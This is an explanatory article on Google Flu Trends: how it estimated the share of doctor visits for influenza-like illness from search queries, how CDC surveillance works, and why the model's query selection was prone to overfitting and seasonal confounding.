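# Google Flu Trends and algorithm dynamics: how a proxy measure can drift from what it is meant to measure

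## Flu surveillance and the delay that search data were meant to remove

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a free website that estimated flu activity from the queries people typed into Google's search engine. Google built it to anticipate figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal health agency. For the week beginning January 13, 2013, GFT estimated that 10.56% of US doctor visits were due to flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%, according to *Google Disease Trends*, the company's own review of the error by Copeland, Romano and colleagues.

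Google ran the service from November 2008 to August 2015 to track flu faster than official surveillance did. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They reported that official figures lagged by one to two weeks and their own estimates by about one day. Five of the six authors worked at Google and one at the CDC. They hoped that a region with an early, sharp rise in illness could get extra vaccine and a quick investigation of the cause. Lyn Finelli, who headed surveillance in the CDC's influenza division, told CIDRAP News (*Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity*, 2008) that her staff would look at the estimates daily or several times a week and alert state and local health departments to anything unusual.

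### How the CDC counts flu

Nobody counts influenza infections directly, because most are mild and most infected people never see a doctor. The CDC instead tracks a set of symptoms called influenza-like illness (ILI). When GFT ran, ILI meant a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat, and no known cause other than influenza. A patient whose symptoms came from another virus still counted if nobody had identified that virus. The CDC dropped the condition about causes in the 2021–22 season, and it warns in its current guide, *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, that the count can include any respiratory infection with these symptoms.

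The counts come from the Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet), a group of clinics and doctors' offices that report voluntarily. Each week, participating providers tell the CDC how many patients they saw for any reason and how many of them, by age group, had ILI. The CDC turns these counts into a percentage of visits, weighting the states by population. This official series was changing while Google tried to match it, because the network was growing. According to the CDC's *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States* for the 2012–13 season, the network had more than 2,700 providers, of whom about 1,800 reported in a given week, and covered more than 30 million visits a year. The CDC's overview for 2008–09, when GFT started, gives about 2,400 providers, 1,300 of them reporting weekly, and 16 million visits.

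An ILI percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. The CDC calculates one by averaging the percentages for weeks with little influenza over the previous three seasons and adding two standard deviations. The national baseline for 2012–13 was 2.2%, so the 4.52% recorded in January 2013 was about double it. There was a lot of flu that winter, though much less than GFT indicated. Regional baselines ranged from 1.0% in New England to 3.5% in the region covering Arizona, California, Hawaii and Nevada, so a reading of 3% would have been high in Boston but unremarkable in Los Angeles. The percentage can also change when the amount of illness doesn't, because it depends on how many patients come in for other reasons. A clinic that sees 200 patients, 10 of them with ILI, reports 5%. If 40 of the others put off their appointments, the clinic reports 6.25% with the same 10 ILI patients.

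*The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer and colleagues that became the most cited critique of GFT, describes the CDC's estimates as based on laboratory reports. This is imprecise, because the percentage that GFT estimated comes from ILINet's outpatient providers and involves no laboratory test. Laboratories report to the CDC through a separate system. In 2012–13, about 145 of them reported how many respiratory specimens they had tested and how many were positive for influenza. Other systems cover hospital admissions and deaths.

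### Where the delay comes from

The CDC's reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday. The agency asks providers for their totals by the following Tuesday afternoon and publishes the compiled figures on Friday. On that schedule, a visit on Sunday, January 13, 2013 was reported to the CDC by January 22 and included in the national percentage published on January 25, twelve days after the patient saw the doctor. For a visit on Saturday, January 19, the last day of that week, the delay was six days. The percentage remained the newest available until the next Friday, so an official who consulted it on Thursday, January 31 was looking at visits between twelve and eighteen days old.

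Even then the number was provisional, because some providers report late and the CDC adds their data to later releases. The CDC settles a week's figure no sooner than two to three weeks after the week ends, and occasionally revises it months later. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) compared archived first releases with the settled figures. Nationally the revisions were small. Leaving out the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error they report for first releases corresponds to a typical gap of a little under 0.2 percentage points. In the region that includes California, the gap was about 0.8 points, which is large compared with the 3.5% threshold for a flu season there. Officials making decisions during an outbreak therefore had figures that were both old and incomplete.

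Google can count search queries as they arrive, without anyone having to fill in a form. GFT was an early and prominent nowcast, an estimate of the present value of something whose official figure has not yet come out. Ginsberg and colleagues shared estimates from preliminary versions of the model with the CDC every week through the winter of 2007–08. On March 3, 2008, their estimates for the Mid-Atlantic states indicated that the season had peaked in the eighth week of the year and that illness had since fallen sharply. The CDC's figures later confirmed this.

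### From an infection to a search

Much of the later argument over GFT depends on which part of this arrangement people had in mind, so it helps to name the parts. The construct is what a measurement is meant to capture, which for flu surveillance is the amount of influenza in the population. A proxy is something observable that people measure instead, expecting it to move with the construct.

When a man catches influenza, his infection belongs to the construct. If he develops a fever and a cough, he also has influenza-like illness (ILI), and if he then goes to a doctor, that is an ILI visit. He enters the official percentage only if the doctor takes part in ILINet and reports the week's totals. Some people drop out at each step, and the first step also adds people who have the same symptoms from a different virus.

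Someone with flu might search for "flu symptoms" on the first evening, before thinking of seeing a doctor, or might never search. A spouse might search on the patient's behalf, and a healthy stranger might search after watching the news. These searches come from feeling ill or worrying about illness, rather than from the doctor's visit that surveillance reports. Kandula and Shaman call the two signals "intrinsically different." They point out that surveillance systems like ILINet record only illness bad enough to bring someone to a doctor or hospital, and that nobody knows how the severity of an infection affects the chance of a search.

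Google's engineers used statistics to find search queries whose frequency had risen and fallen with the reported percentage of ILI visits. That percentage was GFT's criterion, the accepted measure used to fit or check an instrument. The instrument is the whole procedure that turns observations into a number. For GFT, this was the search engine, the people using it, the chosen queries and the fitted equation. All four had to keep working as they did when the engineers fitted the equation, but Google's flu team controlled only the queries and the equation.

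Searches were a proxy for reported visits, which were themselves a proxy for influenza. A close match between GFT and CDC data is evidence about how well searches track reported visits, but not about how well those visits track influenza. Reported visits are also a poor standard for judging estimates of how many people are ill, because the CDC states in both editions of its overview that its surveillance data can show whether influenza is rising or falling but not how many people have fallen ill.

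Ginsberg and colleagues were careful to define the quantity in their model as the percentage of doctor visits in which a patient has ILI. Google's publicity was less careful. The company's launch statement, as quoted by CIDRAP News, said, "We can estimate how many people have a flu-like illness." On Google's official blog, *How we help track flu trends* (2008) described a correlation between flu-related queries and "the actual flu." Five years later, Copeland and colleagues, writing for a more technical audience, still called GFT a nowcast of "the occurrence of flu."

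In the week GFT launched, Andrew Nowalk, an infectious disease specialist in Pittsburgh, remarked that "it's not even flu symptom reporting, it's flu symptom searches." In the same blog post, *google flu trends* (2008), he also admired how perfectly GFT's curve followed the CDC's chart of "flu incidence," but that chart does not show incidence either.

By the time the estimates went wrong, people commonly read them as the share of the population with flu. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* reported that Google had put the incidence of flu at 10.56% "of the population" in January 2013. In a country of more than 310 million, that would mean over 30 million people ill with flu in a single week. The number was a share of doctor visits. GFT was badly wrong about that share, but neither its figure nor the CDC's 4.52% was an estimate of how many Americans had influenza.

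### Earlier search studies

Before GFT, researchers had tried to track illness without waiting for diagnoses, using calls to telephone advice lines and sales of over-the-counter drugs. Searches were an obvious next candidate, but the search companies held the data.

Gunther Eysenbach, a health informatics researcher working in Canada, got around this by buying an advertisement. During the 2004–05 flu season, Canadians who searched Google for "flu" or "flu symptoms" saw an ad that asked whether they had the flu and linked to a patient education site. As an advertiser, Eysenbach could see how often the ad appeared and was clicked. Clicks rose and fell with confirmed cases, according to the review *Social media*. In *Infodemiology and Infoveillance*, written a few weeks after the GFT paper made headlines, Eysenbach pointed out that his 2006 study was the first to find such a correlation, and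 that the searches had matched the following week's cases.

For *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, Polgreen, Chen and colleagues had actual query logs because two of them had worked at Yahoo. They counted US searches from March 2004 to May 2008 that contained "flu" or "influenza," excluded those that also mentioned birds or pandemics (and, in one version, vaccination), and divided the count by the total number of searches. They fitted one model to the percentage of laboratory cultures positive for influenza and another to deaths from pneumonia and influenza, rather than using ILI visits. Search frequency led positive cultures by one to three weeks and deaths by up to five weeks.

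A positive culture indicates influenza infection much more directly than a doctor's note of fever and cough, so the Yahoo study's target was closer to the construct than GFT's. The fit was modest, though. Searches two weeks earlier accounted on average for about 38% of the variation in positive cultures within a region. Polgreen and colleagues also worried that news reports or a celebrity's illness could set off searches, but they expected such surges to be short-lived and easy to spot.

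Their paper appeared online on October 27, 2008, about two weeks before GFT launched. Google added scale, a procedure that picked the queries automatically, and a public website with new estimates every day.

### Versions and closure

GFT went through four versions in the United States, and it matters for any claim about its accuracy which of them produced the numbers.

- **November 2008.** Google announced the service on November 11. The draft paper it posted at the time described 53 search terms and a separate model for each of nine regions, as CIDRAP News reported. The published paper has 45 queries and a single model for all regions.
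- **2009.** Google revised the model, including its list of queries, after it had underestimated ILI in the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic. This second version produced the January 2013 figure.
- **August 2013.** Google retrained the model after the overestimates of the previous winter. It made the change public on October 29, according to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*.
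- **August 2014.** Google replaced the model with one that took in the CDC's figures as the season went on. Earlier versions had used them only for training. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced it on October 31, by which time the service covered 29 countries.
- **August 2015.** Google stopped publishing estimates. The archive described in Delphi's *Google Flu Trends* ends with the 32nd week of that year.

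The same archive begins in autumn 2003, five years before the launch. Its early values are a later model's estimates for past winters, so nobody could have acted on them at the time.

Google's engineers gave conflicting accounts of how they maintained the model. Copeland and colleagues wrote that they had updated it only once since 2008, and that they had not done so annually because the 2009 version was doing well. A year later, Stefansen wrote that they had retrained the original model once a year. Kandula and Shaman date the revisions to 2009, 2013 and 2014, which fits the account by Copeland and colleagues, at least for the United States.

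In its closing announcement, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google said that instead of maintaining its own website it would "empower institutions who specialize in infectious disease research" to build their own models. It would send its search data on flu and dengue directly to Columbia University's school of public health, to Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and to the CDC's influenza division, and it would keep the old estimates public. The announcement did not mention accuracy as a reason. Comstock's *Google Flu Trends website shuts down; will send data to Boston Children's* reported that Google, when asked, said the change did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data and was unrelated to the company's restructuring under its new parent, Alphabet.

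Kandula and Shaman speculate that GFT's reputation for overestimating may well have contributed to Google's decision to stop publishing estimates. The circumstances fit this explanation only loosely, because Google had introduced a new model just one season earlier and kept supplying researchers with the search data after it stopped publishing.

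## How the model turned searches into an estimate of doctor visits

The first version of GFT was a straight-line equation with one input, the share of all Google searches that used any of 45 queries. Rajan Patel, one of the Google scientists behind it, called it "a simple linear model," and building and testing it took about a year (Friedman, 2013, *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*). Choosing the 45 queries took far more computing than fitting the equation.

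### Counting the searches

Ginsberg and colleagues worked from five years of Google's search logs, covering hundreds of billions of searches. They kept the 50 million most common US queries, on every subject, and excluded billions of rarer ones. They then counted how often people entered each remaining query in each state and week. Each exact string of words counted as a separate query, so "indications of flu," "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" were three different queries.

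Google's traffic was growing and also varied over the year, so the count for a query could rise simply because people were using Google more. The engineers therefore divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week to get the query fraction. If people in Utah made a million searches in one week and 300 of them were "flu symptoms," the query fraction was 0.0003. But the fraction can also fall because people search more for other things. If they made 200,000 extra searches about an election, the same 300 flu searches would give a fraction of 0.00025.

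### Testing 50 million queries

Google fitted the model to the CDC's weekly percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) in each of nine surveillance regions, from September 28, 2003 to March 11, 2007. The CDC supplied no percentages outside the flu season, which left 128 weeks of data per region. GFT still produced estimates for the summer, but Google had nothing to check them against.

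The engineers tested each query separately in each region to see how well its query fraction alone could reproduce the CDC's percentages. They used four-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on data that wasn't used to fit it. They divided a region's 128 weeks into four sets of 32, fitted a line to three of the sets, used that line to estimate the fourth, and calculated the correlation between those estimates and the CDC's figures. They did this four times, leaving out a different set each time, so every query had four correlations per region and 36 across the nine regions. Testing 50 million queries in nine regions took 450 million models, and the engineers spread the work over hundreds of machines.

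Ranking the queries required a single score for each. A plain average of the 36 correlations would understate differences near the top of the scale, because going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a much bigger improvement than going from 0.50 to 0.55. The engineers first converted each correlation *r* with Fisher's Z-transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale, an increase in correlation from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.07, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36. A query's score was the mean of its 36 transformed correlations. Using all nine regions also gave some protection against chance matches, since a query that happens to match the flu curve in one region is much less likely to match it in all nine.

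The procedure did not use the meaning of a query. Ginsberg and colleagues considered removing queries unrelated to flu at the outset, but they feared losing useful ones. They also reasoned that if the best-scoring queries were unrelated to flu, that would be evidence against the method. Google later made a similar procedure available to the public. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that takes any pattern over time or across places and finds the queries that best match it.

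The engineers also considered time lags between searches and visits, but left them out of the model. GFT therefore matched each week's searches with the same week's visits. It was ahead of the CDC because Google could count searches quickly, and this lead didn't depend on people searching before they saw a doctor.

To decide how many queries to keep, Ginsberg and colleagues added up the query fractions for different numbers of top-scoring queries and measured how well each sum fitted the weeks they had left out. The top 45 queries gave the best fit, and the researchers classed all of them as related to flu-like illness, although topics like "high school basketball" appeared further down the ranking.

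### The equation

The final model is a line relating two shares:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

- **P** is the share of doctor visits, in a given region and week, in which the patient has ILI.
- **Q** is the share of searches, in the same region and week, that used any of the 45 queries.
- **β₀**, the intercept, sets the overall level of the estimates.
- **β₁**, the slope, sets how strongly the estimate responds to a change in searching.
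- **ε** is the error, meaning whatever part of P the line misses.

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability P is the natural logarithm of its odds, P/(1 − P). If 2% of visits are for ILI, the odds are 0.0204 and the log-odds are −3.89. At 4%, they are 0.0417 and −3.18. Log-odds can take any value, and converting them back always gives a percentage between 0 and 100. A straight line fitted to the raw percentages could give a negative estimate in a week with little flu.

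There was also an empirical reason for using log-odds. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), written with members of Google's flu team, found that the relation between individual queries and ILI was roughly a straight line on this scale. For percentages this small, log-odds behave almost like ordinary logarithms, so the equation relates proportional changes in searches to proportional changes in the estimate. If the estimate is 2% and the share of flu searches doubles, the new estimate is 3.9% with a slope of 1 and 3.4% with a slope of 0.8.

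The equation printed in *Nature* has no intercept, but the manuscript by Ginsberg and colleagues includes one. The omission is probably an abbreviation. Without an intercept, the line would have to pass through the point where half of all visits and half of all searches are flu-related, which is far from the data. Lampos and colleagues also include an intercept when they restate the model.

Google fitted the line to all nine regions at once, using 9 × 128 = 1,152 data points. It then used the same intercept and slope for the whole country. To get an estimate for Utah, Google put Utah's value of Q into the equation.

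### How much each query counted

The model had no separate coefficient for each query. Because the engineers added the query fractions together, a query that people entered ten times as often as another had ten times the weight. Ginsberg and colleagues listed the topics of the 45 queries with the search volume for each. Grouping their topics gives the following shares:

| Topic | Number of queries | Share of search volume |
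|---|---|---|
| Complications of influenza, and their symptoms | 15 | 41% |
| Influenza itself: names, symptoms, remedies, antiviral drugs | 16 | 19% |
| Related diseases, and their symptoms | 3 | 17% |
| Antibiotics | 3 | 13% |
| Cold and flu remedies | 8 | 10% |

The 16 queries about influenza itself had barely more weight than the three about related diseases. One of those three, the name of a related disease, accounted for 13% of the volume, while the single query about an antiviral drug accounted for less than 1%. If searches for the related disease doubled and everything else stayed the same, Q rose by 13%, compared with less than 1% for the antiviral, although doctors prescribe such drugs specifically for influenza.

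Cook, Conrad and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, examined the same model in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011). They found that 14% of its queries contained the word "flu," but these made up only 2% of its search volume. They gave strep throat, a bacterial infection, as an example of a related disease.

A query's weight thus depended on its popularity, not on how well it tracked ILI. Copeland and colleagues later acknowledged that a change in the seasonal pattern of even one query could distort the estimates. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) lists the single sum among the model's main limitations, because it could not adjust when people changed how they searched and some queries became worse guides to flu than others. The sum had the advantage of leaving only two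 numbers to estimate, the intercept and the slope. The final fit therefore had little room to follow random noise, although the choice of queries left much more.

### How well the estimates matched

Over the weeks used for fitting, the correlation between the model's estimates and the CDC's percentages averaged 0.90 across the nine regions, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96. Google had set aside 42 later weeks per region, from March 18, 2007 to May 11, 2008, which it did not use to choose the queries or fit the line. In those weeks the correlation averaged 0.97, ranging from 0.92 to 0.99. In a further check against figures from Utah's health department, the correlation was 0.90 over 42 weeks.

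Models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. This one improved from 0.90 to 0.97, probably because the test was easier. Since the CDC reported only during flu seasons, the 42 weeks covered the end of one season and the whole of the next. One large rise and fall is easier to match closely than four winters of different sizes. The test had 378 data points across the nine regions, but they all came from about the same winter. The results were good evidence that the model worked in 2007–08, but much weaker evidence of how it would do in an unusual year.

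*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, an independent study, confirmed the close match between the estimates and surveillance data. R², the square of the correlation, was 0.91 nationally over the period used to fit the model. It was at least 0.75 from May 2008 to March 2009, when the model was running on new weeks as they came in.

Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, but it does not detect errors of level. If GFT had reported exactly twice the CDC's percentage every week, the correlation would have been 1. Cook and colleagues therefore also calculated the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors more weight. For the original model it was about 0.6 percentage points from September 2003 to March 2009. That is fairly small at the height of a season, when ILI visits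 can exceed 4%, but large in a week when the true figure is 1.5%.

A constant error within one region could also go unnoticed. The equation used the same intercept for every region, even though normal ILI levels differ widely between, for example, New England and the region that includes California. If the estimates were always too high in one region and too low in another, the correlation within each region could still be very high.

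### What had to stay the same

People get ill and then search, and GFT used the searches to estimate the illness. This works only if a given amount of illness keeps producing the same amount of searching. Yang and colleagues expressed this condition mathematically for their own model, which they offered as a justification for linear models of this kind in general. They assumed that search volumes in a given week depend only on that week's ILI activity, through fixed coefficients, and on random variation. This assumption leaves out the effects of news coverage and changes to the search page.

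A simpler equation shows what can go wrong. It is only an illustration, and Google did not use it:

Q = g[pa + (1 − p)b]

Here *p* is the share of people who are ill, *a* is the fraction of ill people's searches that are about flu, and *b* is the same fraction for people who are well. The factor *g* is the effect of the search engine. It starts at 1 and rises if, for example, Google begins suggesting flu queries to people who have typed something else. For simplicity, the equation assumes that ill and well people search equally often overall.

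Suppose that 4% of people are ill, that a = 0.02, b = 0.0002 and g = 1. Ill people then contribute 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008 to Q, and well people contribute 0.96 × 0.0002 = 0.000192. Together that makes Q = 0.000992. Anyone who knows the three constants can work backwards from Q to the share of people ill:

p = (Q/g − b) / (a − b)

This gives the correct 4%. Now suppose that alarming news triples *b* to 0.0006 and nobody else falls ill. Well people contribute 0.000576, and Q rises to 0.001376. An analyst who still uses the old constants gets (0.001376 − 0.0002) / 0.0198, or about 5.9%.

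Changes in the other two constants can also shift the result. In each row below, 4% of people are ill and the analyst keeps using the old constants.

| What changes | Q | Estimated share ill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000992 | 4.0% |
| Well people search for flu three times as often (b triples) | 0.001376 | 5.9% |
| The search engine produces 20% more flu searches (g = 1.2) | 0.001190 | 5.0% |
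| Ill people search for flu a quarter less often (a = 0.015) | 0.000792 | 3.0% |

Someone who sees only Q can't tell these causes apart. A value of 0.001376 could mean that 5.9% of people are ill, that well people are worried, or that the search engine is producing 39% more flu searches than before. Comparing the estimate with the official count can reveal the error, but only after the delay that GFT was meant to remove.

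Worried people distort the estimate by the largest proportion when there is little flu. Tripling *b* adds about two percentage points however many people are ill, which raises an estimate of 4% to 5.9% but triples an estimate of 1% to 3%.

The values of *a* and *b* above are invented, and the hundredfold gap between them is probably too large. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021) measured something close to this gap in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*. In spring 2015 they asked 654 members of a US survey panel, whose browsing histories they could access, whether anyone in the household had had a fever and a cough since November. Trained coders picked out the searches that looked like those of someone with symptoms. Such searches were 1.57 times as common when someone in the household had been ill (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.34).

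That ratio understates the difference during the illness, because it covers a whole season and even people who fell ill were well for most of it. If the illness lasted one week out of 25, a hundredfold increase in searches that week would raise the season's total about fivefold, while a ratio of 1.57 would correspond to an increase of about fifteenfold. Fifteen is a loose guess, because the survey was small, only 13% of those invited answered, and they had to remember symptoms from months earlier. But if *a* is only 15 times *b*, well people make most of the flu searches even when 4% of the population is ill. Tripling *b* would then raise an estimate of 4% to almost 18%.

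The illustration leaves out the step from illness to a doctor's visit, which can also change. Cook and colleagues point out that the CDC's percentage depends partly on how readily people with symptoms seek care. In the survey by Wojcik and colleagues, 33% of respondents said they had looked up their symptoms online without consulting a health care provider, 26% had done both, and 6% had only consulted a provider. If some of those who only searched had also gone to a doctor, ILI visits would have risen with no change in illness or searching, and GFT would have missed the increase.

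### The warnings in the original paper

Ginsberg and colleagues saw part of this problem. They wrote that people without symptoms also used the 45 queries, and that the correlations were meaningful only across large populations. They were unsure whether the model would keep working in a pandemic. It would if ill people entered the same queries as before, but "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might increase searches (a rise in *b* in the illustration) and exaggerate the estimates.

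They also warned that unusual events, such as the recall of a popular cold or flu remedy, could cause false alerts. In their list of topics, remedies made up about 10% of the search volume, so a recall that tripled those searches would raise Q by about 20%. A smaller version of this happened as soon as GFT launched. The *New York Times* printed one of the queries in its story about the service, and Copeland and colleagues recall that Google immediately saw more searches for it. This was one reason Google kept the list of queries confidential.

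Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that GFT was not designed to replace traditional surveillance networks or laboratory diagnosis. Search data couldn't show the age of the people falling ill, as surveillance data often can, or which virus was responsible. The researchers thought the estimates would be most useful to officials as a reason to investigate further and collect direct measurements.

All of these warnings are about the people using the search engine. The paper contains no warning that Google's own changes to the search engine might alter how often people entered the 45 queries, although Google was best placed to know about such changes.

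## Choosing queries by their match with past winters

The 45 queries that Google chose for GFT all concerned flu-like illness, but 19 of the next 55 in its ranking were unrelated to it. Those 19 made up 56% of the search volume of the 55, according to the list of topics that Ginsberg and colleagues published. They included "high school basketball" and, at number 81, "oscar nominations".

High school basketball and the Oscar nominations have no connection with illness, but Americans search for both during flu season because the games are played in winter and the nominations are announced in January. If Google had kept all 100 queries, unrelated ones would have supplied 28% of the searches in the model. In the engineers' own tests, the fit dropped steeply once they added "oscar nominations" to the sum.

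David Lazer and colleagues argued in their 2014 critique that matching 50 million search terms to 1,152 data points is very likely to turn up terms that fit the past course of flu but are "structurally unrelated" to it, and so can't predict its future. They called this overfitting and described the first version of GFT as "part flu detector, part winter detector." They also coined the term "big data hubris" for the often unstated assumption that large new datasets can replace traditional data collection and analysis instead of adding to them.

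Lazer and colleagues appear to be wrong that GFT's developers reported weeding out seasonal terms, such as those about high school basketball. Morris (2024), in *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, likewise writes that Google left out queries on unrelated topics. Ginsberg and colleagues describe no weeding by hand. In their account, basketball queries ranked too low to be included. Because the procedure ignored meaning, the fact that all 45 queries were about illness is evidence in Google's favor, which it would not be if engineers had removed the unrelated queries themselves.

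### What chance alone could produce

A model is overfitted when it fits chance patterns in the data used to build it, which won't recur in new data. Testing many candidate queries makes this more likely, a problem statisticians call multiple comparisons. If none of the 50 million queries had any relation to flu, about 2.5 million would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) demonstrates the effect with simulated data. In samples of 60 observations, the best correlation between a target and a set of unrelated variables was higher with 6,400 variables than with 800. A combination of just four unrelated variables could match the target very closely.

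Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived how large the best accidental correlation tends to be. For *p* series of random noise and *n* independent observations, their result implies roughly

r ≈ √[(2 ln p − ln ln p) / n]

If *p* is 50 million, for example, the expression in brackets is 32.6. The best match would then be √(32.6/128), or about 0.50, over the 128 weeks of a single region, and about 0.17 over all 1,152 data points. Doubling the number of candidates to 100 million raises the 0.50 to just 0.51, because the number enters the formula only through its logarithm.

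The queries at the top of Google's list did far better than that. When Ginsberg and colleagues plotted the fit of models with different numbers of queries, the scale of their graph started at 0.85, which no single series of independent noise would come close to.

GFT added 45 queries together, though, and a sum of noise series can fit much better than any one of them. Each of the 45 best noise series matches the target a little, and the parts that don't match partly cancel out in the sum. If all 45 had equal volume, their sum would correlate with the target at about 0.95 over 128 points and 0.7 over 1,152. GFT's average correlation of 0.90 on the weeks used to build it is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In a similar example from genetics, Fan and colleagues modeled one gene's activity in 90 people by selecting 25 out of 47,292 other measurements, and the correlation was 0.92. They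 argue that this figure should be compared with the best fit that any 25 unrelated measurements could have achieved by chance.

Google's best defense against this objection is that GFT's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the 42 weeks of data Google had set aside. A sum of noise series that matched the earlier weeks by chance would have an expected correlation of zero with the new ones.

### How much information four winters contain

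The calculation above treats every week as separate evidence, but a week with a lot of flu usually follows another such week, and most search terms also change gradually. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) describes a correction that goes back to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935. It replaces the number of observations with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. In the simplest case, where each week's value has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous week's in both series, the number of weeks is multiplied by (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.1. The 128 weeks are then as informative as about 13 independent observations. As the week-to-week correlation approaches 1, the whole record amounts to "essentially a single observation," in the words of *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022).

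The formula by Fan and colleagues no longer works for so few observations, but the exact distribution of chance correlations gives a best match of about 0.97 among 50 million unrelated series. Random series that change slowly could therefore match a single region's flu curve as closely as Google's best queries did, although independent noise could not. Using nine regions protects against chance matches less than 1,152 independent data points would, because the regions went through the same four winters and flu often rises across much of the country within a few weeks.

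Statisticians have known for a century that unrelated series can match closely. In 1926 George Udny Yule published what he called a nonsense correlation, between the share of English and Welsh marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) gives the correlation as 0.95 for the years 1866 to 1911. Both series fell over the period, for unrelated reasons.

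A longer record removes some nonsense correlations. According to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2025), the measured correlation between two series approaches its true value as the record grows, provided that both series keep returning to a stable average and their past values don't influence later ones for too long. More winters of data would have helped Google in the same way, but the team had no search data from before 2003.

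I think the "big data hubris" charge is strongest here. Google had hundreds of billions of searches, which made each query fraction very precise, but it had only four winters of flu to compare them with, and more searches could not increase that number. The charge is less fair as a description of what the paper proposed, because Ginsberg and colleagues had written that GFT was not meant to replace official surveillance.

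### Queries that follow the calendar

More winters of data would not have removed the correlation between basketball and flu, because it is genuine: both rise every winter. The time of year is a confounder, something that makes two series move together although neither affects the other. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* compares a chance correlation to finding two unrelated people who look alike, and a genuine but unintended one to bumping into an acquaintance in a big city.

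A purely seasonal query can closely match flu visits. Suppose that flu visits follow a bell-shaped curve over a 33-week season, with a standard deviation of four weeks. Suppose also that searches for some winter pastime follow a curve of the same shape, but peak in the same week every year.

| Gap between the flu peak and the pastime's peak | Correlation over the season |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.97 |
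| 2 weeks | 0.89 |
| 4 weeks | 0.61 |

A query with no information about illness can therefore score 0.97 in a winter when flu arrives at the usual time. The severity of the winter does not affect this score.

A seasonal query matches flu less closely over several winters than over one, because flu peaks at different times in different years. But with only four winters to compare, a seasonal query can still score well if flu peaked at about the same time in most of them.

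### What Google's checks could show

Google's model had done about as well in the season held out of the fitting as in the others, and Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that "we were not over-fitting."

Only the final 42 weeks support this argument. Google ranked queries by four-fold cross-validation, which tested each query on weeks left out of its fit. But the engineers then picked the best of 50 million queries by their scores on those weeks, so the scores were no longer a fair test. They also used those weeks to decide to keep 45 queries, so the weeks were not a fair test of that choice either.

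The model's fit to the final 42 weeks is good evidence against overfitting, because Google did not use those weeks to make any of these choices. Even if the correction above reduces them to about four independent observations, an unrelated model would have about a 1% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.97 in one region. Google also ran the final test only once, rather than picking the best of many attempts.

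They are much weaker evidence against seasonal confounding, because searches for seasonal topics such as high school basketball would have risen that winter too. The 2007–08 flu season in the Mid-Atlantic states peaked in late February, a normal time, so a model made only of seasonal queries could have passed this test. To test for seasonal confounding, Google needed an outbreak at an unusual time of year, and the first one came with the 2009 pandemic.

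Using nine regions gave some protection against queries tied to a national calendar. Flu often peaks in different weeks in different parts of the country, whereas the Oscar nominations come out on the same day everywhere, so a query tied to such a date scored lower in regions where flu came early or late. In a winter when flu peaked in all the regions at once, comparing them would have done little to expose such queries.

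I think the topics of the 45 queries are Google's most convincing evidence that the matches were not due to chance. Only a small fraction of 50 million queries on all subjects can have been about flu-like illness, so accidental matches would have put a random assortment of subjects at the top of the list.

But a query about illness can still be a poor indicator of flu. In an interview for Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer pointed out that terms like "coughs" or "fever" may indicate other seasonal diseases. People may search for strep throat more often in winter, for example, whether or not influenza is spreading. Such a query can match the flu curve for much the same reason that basketball does, and checking the topics of the queries would not reveal the problem.

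GFT was more than a winter detector. Cook and colleagues found that the original model peaked in the same week as the CDC's series in three of the six seasons before the pandemic, including 2003–04, when flu peaked in December, and 2007–08, when it peaked in February. A curve that peaks in the same week every year can't match both. "Part flu detector, part winter detector" therefore seems a reasonable description, but nobody outside Google could work out how large each part was, because the company kept the list of queries confidential.

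### Taking the season out

*Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation* (Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues, 2017) tested for the seasonal problem. It used Google Correlate, a public matching tool, to find the 100 US queries that best matched ILI between June 2004 and March 2009. Only 21 of them were about flu-like illness. Many of the rest were about baseball's spring training, and others included "spring break dates," "wrestling singlets" and "banff film festival."

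By comparison, 81 of the top 100 queries in Google's original ranking were related to illness. Google's regional test probably accounts for some of the difference, since Hansen and colleagues matched a single national series. Their data also included summers, which GFT's training data left out. Including summers favors any query that is common in winter and rare in summer.

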